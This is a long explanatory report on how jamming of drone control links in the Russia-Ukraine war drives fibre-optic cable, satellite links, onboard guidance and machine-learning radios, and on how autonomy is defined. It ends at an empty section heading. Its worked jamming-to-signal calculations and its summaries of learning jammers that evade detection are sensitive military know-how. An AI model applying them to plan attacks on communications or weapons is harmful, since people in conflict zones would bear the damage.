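# How the contest over drone control links pushes militaries toward onboard autonomy and faster software updates

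## Control links, jamming and the meaning of autonomy

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, small drones have become the main strike weapon for both sides. They now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A person controls nearly all of these drones over a radio connection, the control link, which carries commands to the drone and usually carries its video back. Each side tries to cut the other's control links and alters its own drones so that the links hold, or so that a drone can finish its flight without one.

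The contest over drone control links may push militaries toward weapons that guide themselves, change their software often and go through less testing. These are separate claims, and checking them requires defining some terms first.

### How a person flies a strike drone

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with a camera in its nose and an explosive charge on board. The pilot wears video goggles and steers by what the camera shows. A command link carries the pilot's stick movements by radio to a receiver on the drone, and a separate video link sends the camera's picture back to a receiver near the pilot. Video needs far more data than commands do, so the two links usually use different frequencies, and a pilot can lose one while the other still works.

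According to CSIS, hitting a target with a single FPV drone takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

Many drones also carry a receiver for GPS or another satellite-navigation system, which calculates the drone's position from the timing of signals from several satellites. An FPV pilot on a short flight can navigate without it by following roads and tree lines on the video, but long-range attack drones depend on it much more. Satellite navigation is separate from the control link and carries no commands, so an enemy can attack one without attacking the other.

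Jamming means transmitting radio noise or false signals so that a receiver loses the signal it needs. Its effect depends heavily on distance, because in open air the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Antennas and signal coding change this figure a great deal in practice, but the jammer's signal still grows stronger relative to the pilot's as the drone approaches the jammer. This is why a command link tends to fail late in the flight, when the drone is closing on a target with a jammer nearby. Losing height also weakens the link, because hills and buildings then block the path to the pilot. CSIS lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth alongside electronic warfare as things that sever the link, after which most of these drones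 fall out of the sky or drift off course.

Spoofing means transmitting fake signals, usually satellite navigation signals, that a receiver accepts as genuine. When a receiver is jammed, it reports no position, so the drone's software can detect the loss and respond as programmed. A spoofed receiver reports a plausible but false position, and the drone may fly steadily to the wrong place. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a philosophical paper on terminology, points out that many jamming and spoofing attacks cover an area rather than target a single aircraft.

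### The adaptation cycle

In the adaptation cycle, one side fields a measure, the other counters it, and the first changes again. Suppose one side fields a drone whose command link uses a particular band of frequencies. The drone works well until the other side's monitoring crews pick up its transmissions or examine wrecks, learn which band it uses, and place jammers that cover it. As losses climb, pilots complain to the manufacturer, which moves the link to another band, fits a radio that switches between bands, replaces the radio with a cable, or adds software that flies the last stretch without the pilot. The altered drone works well for a while, and then the cycle repeats.

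*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier CSIS study based on dozens of interviews and with figures up to 2024, describes how the American manufacturer Skydio adapted to Russian jamming. Skydio had built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, and the drone used fixed frequencies. In 2022, Russian jamming disrupted the X2's communications, reduced its range and damaged Skydio's reputation with Ukrainian units. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a successor, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

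That remedy was a whole new aircraft, but a software remedy can come much faster. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies incoming drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type to retrain its recognition model, CSIS reports, and its team then upgrades all the stations remotely. Because Zvook's detection does not depend on radio, the case shows only how quickly a retrained model can reach the field. Militaries have another reason to put their changes into software because, according to the same study, an opponent can copy a hardware design within weeks but takes much longer to imitate encrypted software.

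The stages so far overlap, but their order is fairly clear. In 2022 Ukrainian forces relied on commercial drones such as the DJI Mavic, a Chinese camera drone, and on easily assembled FPV drones. Jammers multiplied along with the drones, and by 2024, when Ukraine built about 2 million drones, both sides were jamming on a mass scale. Fibre-optic drones and terminal homing then spread in response. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin glass cable in place of the radio link. In terminal homing, or target lock, a person selects the target and onboard software steers the drone to it through the last part of the flight. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of that year's output. In the newest stage, area search, the drone flies to an assigned area and chooses what to attack. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed an early example, the V2U, in February 2025.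 It can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia was still refining the V2U in 2026, according to CSIS, and most drones on both sides still needed their link.

### What software can take over

Software can do part of a pilot's job while the pilot does the rest, so it helps to break a strike flight into six functions: stabilising, navigating, recognising, tracking, selecting and attacking.

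Stabilising is the most basic function. A quadcopter tumbles unless a small computer adjusts its motors many times a second, so every quadcopter has one. Navigating means reaching a place without a pilot steering. This is easy with satellite reception. Without it, a drone can compare successive camera images of the ground and combine them with motion sensor readings, a method called visual-inertial odometry. Skydio's version at first worked only below 30 m, because from higher up the camera found too few distinct features to follow. The company later extended it to 300 m, according to CSIS.

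Recognition software first detects that something of interest is in view, then classifies it, for example as a vehicle or a person. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap whose model can identify tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. A model can therefore recognise more kinds of object than a weapon should attack. The object classes or sensor patterns that a weapon is set to treat as targets are called its target profile.

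Tracking means following the same object from one video frame to the next while both it and the drone move. Selecting means choosing which object in view to strike. Attacking means carrying out the strike. In terminal homing, a person selects the target, and the software tracks and attacks it.

Lundgren and Wood work with a similar list from American doctrine (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and argue for assessing autonomy one function at a time. In their example, software that tracks a target a soldier has already identified is much less troubling than software that finds the target itself and leaves the tracking to a soldier, though each automates one of the two functions.

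### When a weapon counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone that stabilises, navigates, recognises and tracks by itself does not meet this definition unless it also selects and attacks targets by itself.

The American definition is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 edition had "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the new edition defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. On 5 June 2026 a White House memorandum ordered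 the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The definitions here are from the 2023 edition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The ICRC adds that because sensor readings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

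The American and ICRC definitions agree on most weapons but differ over groups of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in an online journal of security law, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The American text allows an operator to select a "specific target group", but nobody has said how tightly bound such a group must be, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. Under the ICRC's wording, the drones seem to be autonomous weapons, because they would be matching vehicles against a profile and the commander would not know which ones they would hit.

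Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the machine is. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition. Lundgren and Wood observe that landmines do too, and they consider this breadth a defect for most purposes. It matters less for drones in Ukraine, where the question is mostly whether a person or the software picked the target.

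The word "can" is harder to interpret. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on the choice to permit it. If so, a software update or a changed setting can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous weapon without visibly changing the aircraft.

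In Ukraine the word "autonomous" has a broader meaning than this. CSIS found that the country has no formal legal or policy definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often apply the term to any uncrewed system, or to one with basic help in navigating or aiming. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces carried out the first fully unmanned operation of the war, attacking with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered every machine by remote control. Manufacturers also have a reason to stretch the term, since it helps to sell products.

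Analysts also use "autonomous" inconsistently. CSIS writes in one place that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and in another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true only if the first refers to a machine that takes a goal and plans its own route and method of attack, while the second refers to one that meets the usual, lower standard of selecting and engaging targets on its own. The main question about any reported autonomous drone is therefore who or what chose the target.

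### Three claims in one

The argument about jamming, updates and testing joins three causal claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Jamming leads to onboard autonomy. In terminal homing, software on the drone can guide it after the link fails near the target, though a person can still choose the target before then. Jamming creates pressure for area search only where the link fails too early for anyone to see a target in time. Autonomy may also have another cause. According to the officers and manufacturers CSIS interviewed, Ukraine's central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more of them, and that aim would exist even without jamming.

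The adaptation cycle leads to frequent software updates, but it also leads to hardware changes. Skydio responded with a new drone, and other drones now use fibre-optic cables. Developers also retrain recognition models for reasons unrelated to radio, such as new camouflage and decoys, so a high number of updates would not show how many the jamming contest had caused. Frequent updates also do not imply autonomy, because a force could reprogram its radios every week and never let a drone choose a target.

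Frequent updates lead to less testing, because a full trial of each version may take longer than that version stays in use. Some tests are fast enough to keep up. The Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence keeps a validation dataset of footage that it does not use for training, with images of tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Developers can quickly run a retrained model against such a set and count its false alarms, though the set can include only what somebody has already filmed. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that rewrites its own program in the field almost certainly could not pass the testing that the law requires. In the Ukrainian practice that CSIS describes, however, developers mostly retrain small models on fresh footage and load the result onto the drone, so the finished version could be tested before it flies.

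## Why jamming favours onboard guidance, and what else can answer it

Engineers measure how far a jammer overpowers a pilot by the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S, which is the power of the jamming at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal. If the pilot's and the jammer's antennas have equal gain, meaning that they concentrate their signals equally well, and nothing stands in the way, then:

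J/S = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

*Electronic Warfare*, a set of U.S. Air Force Academy lecture slides, gives cadets the same formula inverted, as signal over jamming. Every link stops working above some jamming-to-signal ratio, which depends mainly on how the radio codes its data.

### Where along the flight the link fails

Suppose a pilot with a 1 W transmitter sends a drone to a target 10.5 km away, a 10 W jammer is beside the target, and the link works until the drone receives about 100 times as much power from the jammer as from the pilot. Halfway there, the drone is equally far from both and the ratio is only 10. After 8 km, it is 2.5 km from the jammer and the ratio is 10 × (8 / 2.5)², or about 100. The link therefore fails about 2.5 km from the target, and at 60 km/h the drone still has two and a half minutes to fly.

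These numbers are only illustrative. The Academy's own example is a radio-steered missile whose link fails at a ratio of about 17. In the same scene, that link would fail 4.6 km out. A pilot who doubled transmitter power to 2 W would gain only about 600 m.

The video link's receiver is near the pilot, 10.5 km from the jammer at the target. With a 1 W video transmitter on the drone, the ratio there would be about 6 when the command link failed. Video tolerates much less interference than commands do, but a pilot may still see video from a drone that no longer receives commands.

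Losing the link 2.5 km from the target is a problem for terminal homing as well as for the pilot, because someone has to see the target before the software can lock on to it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. For the link in the example to last until the drone was 500 m from the target, it would have to tolerate a ratio of about 4,000, which is 40 times its actual limit. Terminal homing can cover the last few hundred metres, but if a jammer cuts the link at 2.5 km, the drone still has about 2 km to fly before homing can take over.

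Jamming can also begin before a drone nears its target. In the summer of 2024, the head of another Ukrainian manufacturer said Russia was placing its jammers along the front line, so pilots had trouble keeping a connection from the moment of launch. Homing that starts only after the pilot has chosen a target does little to solve this problem.

### What terrain changes

Near the ground, some of a radio signal bounces off the earth and partly cancels the signal that travels directly. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electromagnetic warfare journal JED, uses a standard formula for this case, in which a signal weakens with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. If the pilot's and the jammer's signals both weaken this way and their antennas are equally high, the link in the example fails about 3.8 km out.

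Obstacles matter most when the drone descends. If the pilot's antenna stands 3 m above flat ground and a row of 20 m trees stands 500 m short of a target 10 km away, the antenna has no line of sight to anything below about 21 m at the target. A diving drone therefore loses the link in its last moments even if there is no jammer, while the trees don't block the signal from a jammer beside the target.

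Terrain can also shield a drone from the jammer, so it is hard to predict where the link will fail. *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024), an engineering paper on finding jammers from the air, adds a random term to its formula to account for obstacles, terrain and weather. A calculated failure distance is best read as the middle of a wide range.

### Answers that keep a person connected

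The cheapest answer is to change frequency, because a jammer has to transmit on the frequency that the receiver is using. Frequency-hopping radios do this continually. The Academy's slides describe SINCGARS, an American military radio that hops 111 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz. A jammer that cannot follow the hops has to spread its power over the whole band. If the 10 W jammer in the example had to cover ten channels, it would have 1 W for each, and the link would last until the drone was about 1 km out. Changing frequency helps only until the other side's jammers cover the new band, and learning algorithms in radios and jammers can speed up this cycle.

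A second answer is to bring the transmitter closer with a relay drone, which flies behind the strike drone and repeats the pilot's signal. With a 1 W relay 2 km behind it, the drone in the example would keep its link until about 600 m from the jammer. But a relay is another aircraft to fly, and its transmissions help the enemy find it. If it goes down, every drone that depends on it loses its link. Carrier drones take an FPV drone most of the way and release it. This extends the FPV drone's range but doesn't help against a jammer at the target unless the carrier also acts as a relay.

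A satellite terminal's antenna points up, so hills and distance from the pilot matter much less, and a jammer on the ground is off to one side. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that Oleksii Babenko, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, joked on a stream in March 2026 that a pilot using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, could fly from a café in Kyiv. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence site, also published a photograph of a wrecked Russian drone with a Starlink terminal on board. Terminals add weight and draw power, and somebody outside the war can switch the service off.

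A fibre-optic drone unwinds a cable in flight that carries both commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. These drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, when Russia used them against the only road supplying Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. A medic quoted in the article said that the drones watched every route and that Ukrainian logistics "just collapsed". Fibre-optic drones also don't need to climb to stay in sight of an antenna, which makes their crews harder to find, according to a Ukrainian regimental commander cited in *Вони дуже маленькі*, a March 2026 report by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal.

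The cable limits how a drone flies. In 24 Kanal's *Не на оптоволокні*, an interview from May 2026, a drone officer in Ukraine's Azov special-forces brigade said that fibre-optic drones struggle to gain height, fly slower and less far than radio drones, and lose the link if the cable breaks. Because they fly low and slow, mobile teams shoot many of them down before they arrive. Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it* listed the Vyriy Opto 10 among Ukraine's top-ranked strike drones in September 2026. It carries 20 km of cable and a 1 kg load, and costs about $2,000 with a thermal camera. It flies for 21 minutes at a cruising speed of 60 km/h, so the battery and the cable run out at almost the same point. A longer cable needs a heavier spool, which reduces the load or the flight time.

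### Guidance that needs no link

Onboard guidance is the only answer to jamming that does not try to keep the pilot connected. The principle predates the war's AI drones. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security for civilian drones, notes that an autonomous drone continues its mission if it briefly loses its command link, while the same loss is much more serious for a drone that depends on a pilot.

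Much of this software replaces satellite navigation and does not choose targets. Visual-inertial odometry estimates how far a drone has moved from its starting point, so its errors add up. An error of 1 percent of the distance flown would put a drone 2 km off course after 200 km. Comparing the camera's view with a stored map corrects this, because each match gives a fresh position. Ukraine's Defence Ministry described such a system in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* in June 2026. A person flies the drone to an assigned map square, where onboard software takes over and matches roads, rivers and terrain against satellite images loaded before the flight.

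Iryna Terekh of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that her company uses map comparison for the final flight correction, and that a person should still make the last decision (*Without GPS and constant communication*, September 2026). An expert in the same article warned that a drone flying 200 km alone could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Russia also has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

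Visual guidance depends on a clear view of the ground, so it can fail in fog, low cloud or fresh snow. It can also fail if its reference image is out of date. Russian crews have begun painting vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse recognition software.

The table compares the answers at 2025–2026 prices and ranges. The ranges for radio and carrier drones describe Russian FPV drones.

| Answer | Added cost | Range | Added load | New weakness |
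|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing frequency | A radio module or new settings | Usually up to 30 km, per 24 Kanal | Almost none | The enemy learns the new band |
| Relay or carrier drone | A second aircraft | 50–60 km in rare cases with a carrier, per 24 Kanal | None on the strike drone | Losing one aircraft can cut off several |
| Satellite terminal | About $300–420 | Set by battery or fuel | Terminal and its power supply | An outside owner controls access |
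| Fibre-optic cable | About $700–1,000 for 30–35 km | 30–40 km for the longer models, per Atlantic Council | A spool that grows with range | Breakage, low speed, scarce fibre |
| Onboard guidance | A computer for about $100, per Kryzhanivska, plus software | Up to 200 km, per Euromaidan Press | Small computer and camera | Navigation and recognition errors |

### How many drones use each answer

Only fibre-optic drones have anything like a public count. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said the army received 374,000 of them through its procurement agency in 2025, and that deliveries in 2026 had passed 92 percent of that number by April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. At that pace, the army would receive about a million in 2026, or a third of the 3 million FPV drones Ukraine plans to build this year. The true share may be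 higher, because official figures can leave out drones from volunteers and from a scheme that lets units trade points for equipment. A drone commander in the Khartiia brigade said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that direct state supply met at most about a third of what units needed.

Russia's production of fibre-optic drones is usually put at 50,000 a month. That figure comes from the head of Ushkuynik, a Russian manufacturer with a reason to impress. OBOZ.UA's *Россия наращивает производство дронов на оптоволокне* reported that the Institute for the Study of War cited it in September 2025. If the rate has not risen since, a year's output would be about a sixth of the 3.5 million FPV drones that Russia plans to build in 2026.

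Some estimates of fibre use imply far more drones than these counts. Ukrainian News' *China has raised the price of fiber optics for russia 4 times* puts the two countries' combined use in 2025 at 50–60 million km. At 20 km a drone, that is enough for at least 2.5 million drones, while the official and manufacturers' figures add up to about a million. Chinese exports of fibre-optic cable to Russia peaked at 717,500 km in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber*. That is enough for about 36,000 such drones, fairly close to the manufacturer's claim. Unless a great deal of fibre reached Russia by other routes, the larger consumption estimates look too high.

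The mix of drones also varies along the front. In September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The Azov officer thought Russian crews near Dobropillia still flew radio drones more often, but said his side mostly notices fibre-optic drones after shooting them down or finding the cable. Drones with satellite terminals, relays or onboard guidance are harder to count. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

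### Does cable show that jamming does not force autonomy?

The spread of fibre-optic drones is good evidence that jamming does not force militaries to adopt onboard guidance. Ukrainian developers had turned to machine vision partly because drones kept losing their signal, a problem that fibre-optic cable also addresses. The Institute for the Study of War found that through 2024 and early 2025 the Ukrainian and Russian armies had trouble with machine vision and focused on cable, which was simpler and easier to mass-produce.

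One argument against relying on fibre-optic cable is that it was a stopgap that will run out of range and supply. The supply problem is real. Neither Russia nor Ukraine makes its own fibre. Ukraine never did, and its drones destroyed Russia's only factory in the spring of 2025. Data centres are competing for the same fibre, and the American Ceramic Society reported in June 2026 that major Chinese manufacturers had already booked orders into early 2027. The price rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per km, according to Financial Times reporting cited in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. 404 Media gives a much smaller rise, from $2.33 to $5.83, so the increase probably depends on the grade of fibre and the date of purchase.

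Some manufacturers have responded to higher fibre prices by switching to another control link rather than to onboard guidance. Babenko calculated that 35 km of fibre cost about $700 and a Starlink terminal about 18,000 hryvnias, or roughly $420 at the exchange rate he used, according to UNIAN's *Starlink тепер можна купити дешевше, ніж котушку оптоволокна для керування дронами*. The founder of TAF Industries, another Ukrainian manufacturer, told the Financial Times that fibre for a 30 km drone could cost nearly $1,000 and that some companies were choosing wireless control and $300 Starlink terminals instead.

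How far satellite links can answer jamming depends on who controls the satellites. Sputnik's *Runaway Fiber-Optic Prices Tighten Screws on Ukraine’s Drone Production* (2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky complained on 14 November of five days without access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story, so the report needs confirmation. If it is accurate, an army that relies on satellite links can lose them without any jamming.

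The case for onboard guidance is therefore strongest at long range, where cable cannot reach and satellite links are missing or unreliable. Besides navigating, the software in the Defence Ministry's system for strikes up to 200 km behind the front already identifies equipment in the video, marks a target it classifies as valid and steers the drone into its final dive. The published description does not mention a person approving the target.

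## Machine learning on both sides of the radio contest

Machine learning could help one side change the frequency of its control links faster and help the other side find the new frequency sooner. Cognitive electronic warfare is the military term for equipment that senses the signals around it, picks a response, observes the result and adjusts. Its software can recognise a signal, choose how to jam it, or choose the frequency, power or waveform (the way a transmitter shapes its signal) that gets past a jammer. These jobs usually rely on software-defined radios, in which a program sets the frequency and waveform, so one device can change both in a fraction of a second.

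### Recognising a signal

A detector measures the radio spectrum in short slices, turns each slice into an image or a list of numbers, and passes it to a trained classifier. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) describes a small neural network that decides whether a radio channel contains drone video. Its developers trained it on video signals recorded from real FPV drones with a software-defined radio. The software in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) first decides whether a transmitter is flying or on the ground, then narrows down its type. It must also flag any signal unlike those in its training data.

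Classifiers need to flag unfamiliar signals because drones' radios keep changing. According to *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), recent classifiers are typically built on the assumption that their training covered every type of drone, but new hardware and firmware keep producing new types. Retraining on the new signals can also make a network worse at recognizing the old ones. Suitable recordings are also scarce. *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking* (2026) provides about 375 GB from 26 drones of 8 models, but only in the 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands that consumer drones share with Wi-Fi. Drones at the front also use other bands.

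A detector can score well in testing and still make serious errors on cases the test left out. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, recorded three commercial drones indoors from about 2 m away. They trained a detector to distinguish a drone linked to its controller from ordinary background signals, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two) was 99.2 percent. When they switched on the controllers but left the drones off, the detector reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans.

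The team then added such scans to the training data and set a stricter threshold for reporting a drone. False reports fell from 35 to 5 percent, but the share of real links the detector confirmed also fell, from 90 to 40 percent, and 42 percent of all scans were inconclusive. A full scan of both bands took 83 seconds, long enough for an FPV drone at 60 km/h to fly about 1.4 km. A shortened scan took 29 seconds, in which the same drone would fly about 480 m. Receivers that cover a whole band at once can work much faster, but they must still distinguish a drone in flight from a controller on a table.

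### Escaping a jammer by trial and error

Engineers often treat anti-jamming as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The state is the information available to the radio, such as whether the jammer hit its last transmission. The action is a choice of channel, power or waveform. The reward is the amount of data that gets through.

In Q-learning, a common method, the radio keeps a table with an estimate for each combination of state and action. The estimate predicts how much data the radio will deliver from then on if it takes that action, with later deliveries counting for a little less. After each transmission, the radio corrects the entry it has just used:

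new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the new state − old estimate)

Here α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future deliveries count. Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. The radio's last transmission was jammed, and the table's estimate for "switch to channel B at low power" is 10. The radio takes this action, delivers 3 units of data and enters the state "not jammed", where its best estimate is 12. This result gives a value of 3 + 0.95 × 12 = 14.4, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.44. The radio usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to test whether another action works better.

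*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radio that learns this way. The jammer transmits only when it detects a strong enough signal. The radio can choose among 1,212 actions, which combine two channels, 101 power levels and six ways of packing data into the signal. It earned a total reward of 43,737, against 22,195 for a baseline radio that kept its power fixed and changed channel at regular intervals.

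With one channel and only its power to adjust, the learning radio scored 36,552 and the baseline 429. The baseline always transmitted at full power, which the jammer easily detected, while the learning radio lowered its power until the jammer mostly stopped detecting it. This works only against a jammer that listens before it transmits, because lowering power against one that transmits continuously just raises the jamming-to-signal ratio. The baseline was also weak, since it did not hop unpredictably as military radios do.

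The simulated radio trained for about 4,600 episodes of 200 transmissions each, or some 920,000 transmissions, before its share of random choices fell from 100 percent to 1 percent. At one choice per millisecond, that would take 15 minutes, most of an FPV drone's flight, and many of the early transmissions would fail. A practical drone would therefore have to carry a policy trained beforehand and adjust it in flight. The simulated radio recovered quickly whenever the simulated jammer moved, which suggests that such adjustment is possible if the new situation resembles the training.

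Limited onboard computing power is another constraint. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes learned jamming detection as "promising but compute-limited" for small drones.

### When the jammer learns too

Sagduyu's jammer reacts to the radio, but it follows fixed rules. If the jammer also learns, each side's training data goes out of date. Suppose a radio has three channels and the jammer can block one at a time. The jammer starts on channel A, so the radio learns to use B. The jammer then learns that the radio is mostly on B and moves there. But the radio's high estimate for B comes from hundreds of transmissions made while B was clear. With α at 0.1, and leaving future rewards aside, it takes seven failures in a row to halve that estimate. By then the radio may be moving to C, which makes the jammer's data out of date too. A larger α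 would discard old data faster, but the radio would then also abandon good channels after a few random failures.

A drone radio can escape this chase by choosing its channels unpredictably. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, simulated a drone radio with 16 channels against a jammer that predicts the next hop by counting how often each channel follows another. Through trial and error, the radio ended up choosing channels almost uniformly at random, which left the jammer with no pattern to predict.

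A jammer that can block one of 16 channels misses uniformly random hopping 15 times out of 16, or 93.75 percent of the time, however much it has learned. It learns nothing about a truly random sequence by counting past hops, so a good random-number generator should give much the same protection without any training. Grekhov and colleagues argue that ordinary hopping is vulnerable to a jammer that learns, even when the sequence comes from truly random numbers, but their own result suggests otherwise.

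Learning helps more when some channels are better than others, because purely random hopping wastes transmissions on the bad ones. But a radio that favours good channels is easier to predict. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, simulated a radio that balances these risks by limiting the probability of a hit on each transmission. It can also choose between one general model of the channels and several specialised ones. It achieved 95.5 percent of the gain from specialised models when conditions switched in ways it could observe, and avoided 77.7 percent of the loss when specialising did harm. However, the simulated radio was given the probability that the jammer would attack each channel, though not which channels would be attacked. A drone over a battlefield would have to estimate those probabilities from its own failed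 transmissions.

Being faster than the opponent can matter more than learning better. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a simulation study of drone receivers, concludes that frequency hopping works by moving the signal away from the jammer, so a radio must leave each channel before the jammer can react. A radio that hops 111 times a second, as SINCGARS does, spends about 9 milliseconds on each channel. A jammer that needs 5 milliseconds to find the signal and respond can disrupt almost half of each transmission, but one that needs 10 milliseconds responds after the radio has already moved.

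Adapting too slowly can be worse than not adapting at all. A 5G base station chooses how densely to pack data based on periodic reports from the receiving device. In *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a jammer that switched on and off faster than those reports arrived made the base station keep choosing the wrong setting, and only about 62 percent of packets got through on the first attempt. When software detected the jamming and held the setting constant, about 94 percent did. The experiment used a laboratory test platform for mobile networks, without drones.

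Jammers can also learn to avoid detection. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) simulates a radio that starts hopping when it detects jamming, and a jammer that learns to disrupt it without triggering the detector. The jammer cannot see the detector's output, so it infers whether it has been detected from whether the radio's signal has left the channel. The detector groups similar jamming patterns and starts a new group when a pattern fits none of the existing ones. The new jammer was 33 percent more effective and 67 percent stealthier than an earlier learning jammer. Against the new jammer, the new detector was 20 percent more accurate than an earlier detector. The simulation favors the jammer by letting it listen perfectly while transmitting and overhear the receiver's confirmation of each message.

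Machine learning did not give the jammer the advantage in every test. In *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, Hazra and Harshan (2026) used laboratory radios to test a jammer that blocked one channel and monitored all of them with trained classifiers for signs that its victim had escaped. The victim moved to the channel of a cooperating user, and the two adjusted their power so that the energy on each channel hardly changed. The classifiers mostly failed to detect the move, even when their training data included examples of it. The method is for fixed receivers, and keeping those energy levels steady would be much harder with a moving drone.

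### What electronic-warfare units do at the front

Accounts from the front describe a slower contest with more manual work. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* follows an officer with the call sign Secret, whose unit handles electronic warfare and signals intelligence for Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade. His soldiers identify unfamiliar signals themselves, test countermeasures and share what works with other units. When Russian engineers change a drone's programming or hardware, the unit can suddenly, even overnight, lose its ability to bring that drone down.

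In that unit, people do the work that software does in the research papers. Their shared knowledge works like a signal library, a stored collection of known transmissions that equipment or an operator compares with new ones. A trained classifier could shorten the search through such a library, but somebody would still have to record and label the new signals. This account comes from one officer, Secret, and better-equipped units may have automated more.

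Hardware also limits the unit. Pilots on both sides have moved their video links to higher frequencies, and Secret's equipment cannot detect or jam some of them. When he ordered radio equipment that depended on American chips, he waited ten or eleven months for 12 sets, although he needed about 150. Software can choose only among the frequencies that a radio's hardware can reach, so a machine-learning jammer built on the same equipment would have the same gap.

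Manufacturers make larger claims. Mukhina (2026), in *160 grams, 118-km link, and jam-resistance by frequency-hopping*, reported that the Ukrainian company Rise Technologies had unveiled Nakande, a drone communication system that the company says weighs 160 g, has a range of 118 km and hops between frequencies to keep its link under jamming. The range means little without the power and position of the jammer. Frequency hopping is also much older than machine learning, so a radio can hop without using machine learning.

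### Does a faster radio contest favour onboard autonomy?

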